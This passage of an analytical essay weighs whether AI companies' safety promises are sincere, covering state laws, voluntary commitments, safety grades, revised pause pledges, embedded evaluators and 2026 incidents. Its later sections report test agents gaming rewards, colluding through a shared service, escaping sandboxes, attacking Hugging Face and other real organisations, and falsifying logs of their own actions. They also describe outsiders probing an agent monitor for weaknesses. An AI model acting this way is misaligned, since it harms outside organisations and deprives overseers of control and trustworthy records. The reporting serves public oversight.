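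California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires less. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, and the fullest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of revenue for a company at that threshold. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI urged the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead, and industry associations lobbied against it. Anthropic already published most of what the law requires, so endorsing it was another step that required fairly little of the company, and the new costs fell on less open competitors. Those competitors were also large, which differs from the usual account of regulatory capture, in which rules burden small companies.

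New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the Californian model. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support when the governor signed it in December 2025. According to *Wired*, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill in the spring of 2026 that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes if they had published safety reports and hadn't acted recklessly, but Anthropic opposed it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic backed SB 315, an Illinois bill on transparency.

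Most of the election money goes to groups that oppose state rules like these. Leading the Future, a political group that wants one light set of federal rules, raised about $125 million in 2025, much of it from Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman and his wife. It campaigned against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. Meta, which doesn't warn of extinction, has its own political groups. It spent about $26 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent roughly $3 million each.

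Andreessen's account of "bootleggers" who use fear to win regulation therefore applies to Anthropic at most. The biggest spenders, including his own firm, want fewer rules, and self-interest explains their conduct at least as well as it explains Anthropic's.

Anthropic's newer demands deserve more suspicion than its support for SB 53. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei argued that institutions were falling far behind the technology. He wants qualified outsiders to test models for dangers in four areas, including biological weapons and loss of control, and a government agency, like the FAA, with the power to block a model. That is close to the licensing Andreessen warned about. Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly asks legislators to spare smaller companies that aren't at the frontier. An exemption would protect those companies while they stay small, but a start-up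 that hoped to overtake Anthropic would still have to pass the tests, with far less money and experience.

### What the warnings do to an audience

The charge that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms is one of the few that researchers have tested directly. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain and published them in *PNAS* in 2025. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits, then asked how worried they were about various dangers.

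People who had read about AI catastrophe became more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Every group worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. AI researchers also seem to hold both concerns. In the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, more than half thought that false information, authoritarian control and growing inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern.

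These results are strong evidence against a simple psychological version of the distraction charge, in which fear of one danger drives out fear of another. They don't rule out the political version, because parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited space, even if participants can rate every danger as very worrying. Reading a few headlines also differs from weeks of coverage like that of September 2026. Bareis suspects that extinction took the place of data ownership on the agenda, but testing this would require studying what legislators and editors did with their time.

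The evidence that danger attracts buyers is older and less direct. In 1996 the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack published experiments on warning labels for violent television. Students read descriptions of films, some with a warning about violence, and said how much they wanted to watch each one. The warnings made students more interested in the violent films, particularly students who disliked being told what to do. A label that described a film as violent without advising against watching it didn't have this effect.

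So a warning can advertise the thing it warns about, as Serazio and Olson suppose AI warnings do. But the students were choosing entertainment, and violence was part of a violent film's appeal. The possibility that software will escape doesn't make it more appealing to a bank that wants it to read contracts. The experiments also measured curiosity, not purchases, and the warning came from someone other than the film's seller. An effect on customers also couldn't show why a company warns them, because a sincere warning would attract as many buyers as a calculated one.

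## Whether companies do what they promise

The claim that AI companies don't act on their safety talk is easier to check than the other arguments that it is mostly rhetoric, because since 2023 the companies have made specific promises about testing, computing power and the conditions under which they would stop. They have kept many of these promises, but mostly the ones that required little of them.

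### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to let outsiders test their models, to report what the models could and couldn't do, and to guard unreleased model weights. Weights are a model's adjustable numbers, and anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

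Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence of what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken from the original wording, and awarded a point only if a company's own public documents showed it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. Much of the disagreement arose because the promises were vague.

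The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored nothing. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible. No company met all three indicators, so the five that scored anything could have brought the average to 20.8% at most.)

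A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company might protect its model weights well and have good reason not to disclose how. Eight companies also scored zero on rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Secrecy doesn't excuse those scores, because outsiders need to know about a reward for it to encourage reports.

Some of the high scores mean little. The average for watermarking and tracing AI-generated images and sound was 92.2%, partly because companies that made neither got the points automatically. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would have done anyway to sell them. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection could show that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority. The study can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments,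 but they scored best on those that matched their ordinary business.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more ground and relies more on judgement. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. For the July 2026 edition, seven volunteer experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They worked from public documents and from a questionnaire that companies could choose to answer. These are the overall results and three of the six areas:

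| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

The industry's weakest area was existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that could threaten humanity. The companies that warn most about such systems got the best grades in this area, but none scored above a D+.

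The institute is not a neutral judge, since it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, and one of the reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that lobbies for AI laws. The method also favours companies that publish a lot, because ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use. Letter grades also make small differences look bigger. Anthropic's 2.66 was 0.04 short of a B-, and xAI's 0.65 was 0.05 short of a pass.

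These objections apply less to the reviewers' most relevant finding, because anyone can check it by comparing old and new policies. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain dangers. Axios concluded in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

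### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI's best-known broken promise was to give "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to research on how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. It made the promise on 5 July 2023, when it announced a "superalignment" team to do this work, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported days later, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and never came close to providing 20%. In April 2026 *The New Yorker* reported that the team had received 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it.

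Even these figures are hard to judge because the promise was vague. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 300 a year later. If it meant to give the team a fifth of the original machines for four years, the team should have had 20 units, or 6.7% of the new total. If it meant to spread those 20 units over the four years, the team was due only five a year, or 1.7%. The reported share would clearly break the promise on the first reading and roughly keep it on the second. But hardly anyone who read "20%" in 2023 would have expected 1.7%, and the team's members evidently didn't.

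Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. The company said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research. It was using the view that safety is built into AI development as a reason to close a separate safety team. The company may have been sincere, but outsiders can't check its promise once safety work is spread across every team, because they can't tell how much computing power goes to it.

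### What counts as safety work

Estimates for the whole field have the same problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a claim from the film *The AI Doc* that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 on its safety. In September 2025 the researcher Stephen McAleese went through organisations one by one and estimated that there were about 600 full-time technical safety researchers and 500 people in related work such as policy. His method is easier to check, but the total still depends on which organisations and teams he included. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated that safety made up about 2% of AI research publications between 2017 and 2022.

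A company with 1,000 researchers might have 30 who study how to align future systems, 70 who build filters against misuse, and 200 who do post-training. It could truthfully say that 3%, 10% or 30% of its researchers work on safety, depending on which groups it counts. The largest figure is tempting because the same training can serve both safety and sales, as it did with InstructGPT, which became more truthful and easier to sell. A critic would count only the 30, while an executive who thinks safety is built into AI development might count everyone.

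Spending pledges are also hard to judge. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide. That averages at least $200 million a year each, but it is unclear how much of that they would have spent anyway. The most useful figure would be the share of computing power that goes to safety experiments with no immediate product use, measured the same way every year. OpenAI attempted roughly that with its 2023 promise, so its failure to keep the promise matters more than the size of the shortfall.

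### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a major AI company. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. Under the policy, the company would pause training or delay release if its models became more powerful faster than it could put the safeguards in place. The policy allowed exceptions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless development of AI.

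In May 2025, the policy led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards of Level 3, because the company couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. These safeguards cost money and included filters on dangerous questions and tighter security. But about a week before the release, Anthropic had made its promise easier to keep by narrowing the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

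On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause development for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that one-sided commitments made little sense when competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic promised instead to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases.

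METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the part of Anthropic's first risk report that covers AI systems doing AI research. In May, it judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's case relied on a survey of how its staff used the models, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. METR later reviewed two sections of the next report, from August 2026. So the new policy gives outsiders more to criticise than the old one did, but it no longer requires anything to stop if the critics are right.

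### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had already made its framework conditional on its rivals' behavior. In the version of 15 April 2025, it wrote that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. It also promised to check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

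A reasonable argument for this is that OpenAI's refusal to supply instructions for a weapon protects very few people if anyone can already get them from a rival's model. But the conditions don't prevent safeguards from weakening gradually. Suppose three companies block 95%, 90% and 60% of dangerous requests. The one at 90% could cite the one at 60% and drop to 75%, and the one at 95% could then cite the one now at 75% and drop to 80%. Each would still be more protective than the rival it cited, and each could say that its own change added little danger.

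The requirement to announce any adjustment is the best part of the clause because it lets outsiders object. OpenAI itself judges whether the adjustment increases the risk.

### Can one company keep a promise in a race?

The companies defend the revisions with their usual argument that stopping alone would achieve little while rivals carry on. If they are right, a promise to stop was always likely to fail when it was needed, and revising it honestly is better than keeping a rule that everyone privately expects the company to break.

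Critics answer that none of this was new, since Anthropic had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, and that a pledge is supposed to hold when breaking it becomes attractive. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the revisions "moving goalposts" and said the changes had undermined safety frameworks generally. Companies can also use competition to excuse breaking almost any promise. In February 2025, Google cited a global contest for leadership in AI when it dropped its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons.

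The critics have the stronger argument where the companies chose their new terms badly. A company could promise to pause if named rivals do the same and let outsiders verify it. Keeping that promise wouldn't put the company behind, and the offer would give its rivals a reason to accept. Anthropic's condition for pausing is instead that it has a significant lead. If three companies are roughly level, none of them meets that condition, even though a pause would be most useful in a close race.

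Still, the revisions are evidence against the strongest claim, that safety policies have no effect on what companies do. A company doesn't need to rewrite a policy it is happy to ignore. Anthropic rewrote its policy despite the bad publicity, presumably because its staff and others would have held it to the old text.

### Reports and outside tests

The leading companies have kept their promise to publish safety reports more regularly than their other promises. In the White House commitments, the companies promised reports "for all new significant model public releases". These reports, called system cards or model cards, describe the tests a company ran on a new model and what it found. They are often long, and many include embarrassing results.

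The companies didn't always report their testing on time. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later, explaining that the earlier release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, about six weeks before publishing its model card. In each case, people were using the model before they could read how its developer had tested it. Google's and OpenAI's explanations also show how a company can avoid a promise by defining "significant" for itself.

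Outside testing has grown since then. OpenAI has voluntary testing agreements with government institutes in the United States and Britain. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that such assessments protect against blind spots. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR staff test internal models and read non-public evidence. The companies could decide which of that evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the report.

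In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new weaknesses. It's hard to see that exercise as a show, because a company that only wanted praise wouldn't let outsiders publish the faults in its monitoring system.

Internal checks have had some effect too. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. His testimony is reported by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's conversion to a more commercial structure. The coalition found this encouraging but noted that nobody outside the company knows which models these were or why the committee asked.

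### Evaluators inside the companies

The newest promise is also one of the most specific. On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access to Anthropic that employees have, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By December both companies had begun doing this, but on very different terms.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with it, and Anthropic said it would pay for the work directly. The choice was awkward because, as Tom's Guide points out, a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

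Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to the pledge. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic has given up the right to block what they publish. It can ask them to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* adds that evaluators must not own shares in the company or receive funding from it. Other evaluators will get less access, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers will need its permission to publish.

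On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors, each with a limited task, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

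The assessors have less access than employees. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff who aren't on an approved list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. This omission matters most for judging whether companies keep their promises.

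OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Under the terms, OpenAI can't remove a finding from Apollo's reports just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how any removal affects its conclusions.

OpenAI's treatment of its staff makes the reply harder to accept. In October it fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, employees who saw their colleagues fired will probably be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

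Even complete access would leave some questions open. The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to generalize test results beyond the specific settings of the test.

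Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of confidence that an audit can justify. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors get more non-public information and examine the whole company as well as its models. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Anthropic's terms for METR look like a step towards the second level, while OpenAI's separate, narrow assessments seem closer to the first.

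### What turns a promise into a duty

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise whenever it likes. But California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbids false or misleading statements about how they comply. Developers can still revise a framework, but they must publish the change and justify it within 30 days. They must also publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they release it, so a delay like Google's in 2025 could now be illegal.

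A law that holds AI companies to their own safety frameworks gives them a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less. An early dispute showed why the wording of these frameworks matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken such a law with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high risk for cyberattacks, and the group said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misconduct by the model itself, and that these were missing. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods.

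Older laws can also hold companies to their promises. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, but failed to follow its internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

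California is asking for $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. No court has yet tested the allegations. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. If the state wins, reassuring statements about safety will carry a legal risk, and companies may either improve their conduct or say less about it.

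Two other states have passed laws that haven't yet taken full effect. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on verification. From January 2028, it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

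The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models, restrict them or order them off the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The powers are so new that nobody knows how readily the Commission will use them.

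In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their systems' capabilities and conduct, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. OpenAI said that its four new assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This claim may well be true, because the accord commits the company to much less than Altman had promised 17 days earlier.

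After studying the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments state exactly what each company must do and what evidence would prove that it had done so. They also suggested a public progress report after six months. On that schedule, the first reports on the accord would be due at the end of March 2027.

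## What the accidents and pauses of 2026 show

In several accidents in 2026, AI agents under test broke into the computers of outside organisations. California's lawsuit concerns the best known of these. OpenAI and Anthropic both published long accounts of what had gone wrong and halted some of their training while they made repairs. People who think safety is built into AI development can cite the repairs, and their opponents can cite the break-ins. Which side has the better case depends largely on who noticed the break-ins first, who fixed the problem and what each company gave up by pausing.

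### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, where an agent must break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI had switched off its product safeguards to measure the models' full skill, and it intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them instead communicated through a shared software service. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

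The agents were trying to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce every flag, but in their written reasoning they assumed that OpenAI's scoring program would also check how they had obtained each one. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives several causes of the incident. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. The model that led the attack had also learned bad habits in training. Its attempts to probe its surroundings became more common during one training run, and some of them were rewarded. Anthropic had described a similar mechanism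 in 2025, in which a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks began to misbehave elsewhere.

LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what their operators had asked is therefore only half right. The sandbox did have flaws, but the test gave each agent a target other than Hugging Face. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and then went back to searching for a solution. Other agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical in their reasoning.

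OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. According to its technical report, in late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alarm led staff to the ExploitGym agents, but the staff decided not to stop the test. On 5 July, after the shared service crashed, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The company made repairs and resumed testing two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had both missed and failed to act on warning signs.

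By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face caught the intruders, contained them and reported the attack to the police. It told the public on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July over an intrusion into its own research systems. Staff connected the two break-ins the next day.

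### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three cases, the earliest from April, in which Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations. In one, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic hadn't yet reached the third.

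A partner company had built the tests, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic left the tests connected to the internet, so the models didn't need to break out of a sandbox. The models had been told that the tests had no internet access. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

In September Anthropic changed its mind because its researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 episode with small changes. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic had found no sign of misconduct this serious in its checks before release.

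In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic staff found a fourth break-in, from January, that the company's first search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Meta and Google have disclosed similar breaches.

### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced its first training pause on 18 August. Anthropic followed on 31 August with *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), becoming the second of the leading laboratories to disclose a temporary halt, according to Nolan (2026). OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access earlier that month. On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in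 October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

| Company and start | What stopped | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from 23 July | Cybersecurity tests, and for several weeks the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Tests and most training had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | The largest run began on 28 August, and GPT-6 Astra reached selected customers from 3 September |
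| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and testing of its most capable models | Training and internal use resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The restart of 1 October covered training and internal use, not public release |

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the September pause lasted 11 days. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws before it resumed training. It also barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Even so, the weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research reported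 in October came to light three weeks after the restart, as NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* notes.

### Safe products, unsafe laboratories

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra best supports the view that safety is already built into AI development. The model exceeded its authority, which made it both dangerous and a bad product, because customers would not want such an agent. OpenAI caught the fault in ordinary testing and kept the model off the market, as we would expect from Zuckerberg's argument about customers.

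The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit his argument nearly as well. OpenAI says the attack didn't affect customer data or products, and the model that led it was a research prototype the company never intended to release, so customers couldn't have punished OpenAI by refusing to buy it. The people harmed were at another company, whose chief executive said he believed there had been "no malicious intent". The legal pressure came from California's attorney general, four months later.

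OpenAI's products were much safer than its laboratory. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, its models' tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had a program that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it hadn't used it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim is rather generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with the attack in mind. Anthropic likewise says the safeguards on its released models would have prevented its own incidents.

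Safety was therefore built in where there were customers, but largely missing elsewhere. We should expect this if the economic version of the built-in view is right, but it is also that version's main weakness. OpenAI's April 2025 safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, had a similar gap. It required safeguards during development only for models at its highest danger level, Critical, and OpenAI had not placed any model at that level before the attack.

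The order of discovery also counts against the built-in view. Hugging Face's security staff found the attack and disclosed it, OpenAI then made its own disclosure, and that led Anthropic to check its records. If Hugging Face hadn't found the attack, Anthropic's break-ins might have remained unknown for much longer, since the one from January had already gone unnoticed for about seven months. Two organisations in the Anthropic cases suspected nothing, so somebody has to search for this kind of failure rather than rely on victims to report it.

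The repairs came from both product engineers and safety specialists. Much of the work was ordinary computer security, such as cutting network connections and isolating programs from each other. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy from April, before the July disclosures, and had paused most new features. These security measures don't explain why the models tried to get past barriers. Anthropic's alignment researchers investigated that by deliberately training a model on 80 flawed tasks, all of which either had been cheated on in real training or allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. The company's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree.

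Anthropic's earlier work on cheating is better evidence for the built-in view than its response to the accidents. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them. It did both before any public scandal, and customers benefit from models that don't cheat. But Anthropic needed the freeze because it had been producing training tasks faster than it could check them. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Capability work had outpaced the checks, as opponents of the built-in view say it does.

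Learning from accidents, as aviation did, also requires reliable records. METR found that agents had experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained small falsifications. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its monitors read. METR hadn't seen that report when it published its findings, and the two accounts are hard to reconcile. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

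### What the pauses say about sincerity

OpenAI wrote that its repairs had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't put a figure on either. Its two announced training pauses add up to about 25 days. It did say that monitoring uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. If running those models took a tenth of the company's computing power, monitoring them would take about another 2%. Unlike a pause, this alignment tax continues for as long as the monitoring does.

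Most of these pauses are weak evidence of sincerity, because an insincere company would probably have made them too. The agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and any company would shut down parts of a network after such an intrusion, if only to protect its secrets. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release, but a company with no fear of catastrophe might also delay an agent that ignored its limits. These decisions show that safety problems can change what a company does, but they are little evidence of whether its executives fear extinction.

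Some of the admissions are more telling. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which is embarrassing and invites lawsuits. It had little choice but to disclose the Hugging Face attack, because the victim had gone to the police and had already traced some of the activity to OpenAI's systems. Anthropic could more easily have stayed quiet, because the two organisations it reached hadn't noticed the break-ins. A company that cared only about its image might have said nothing, though it would have risked a leak from its staff.

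Outsiders could verify very little about the pauses. OpenAI announced the two-week halt in August only after it had happened, and nobody independent has confirmed which training runs stopped. METR, which was unpaid apart from free use of OpenAI's models, investigated and confirmed the scale of the attack. But OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, and the investigation didn't cover OpenAI's planned repairs. Unlike an air-accident investigator, METR couldn't demand more. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent inquiries into root causes, which would assess, among other things, whether a developer's remedies would work.

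The pauses could also have served a political purpose. On 9 September, three weeks after OpenAI announced its first pause, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) set out the company's case for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. Anthropic called for coordinated pacing across the industry when it announced its own pause. A company that has stopped voluntarily is more credible when it advises on rules for everyone else. Still, neither company would have wanted a break-in by its own agents for publicity, and the accidents gave both practical reasons to stop.

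### Safety cases

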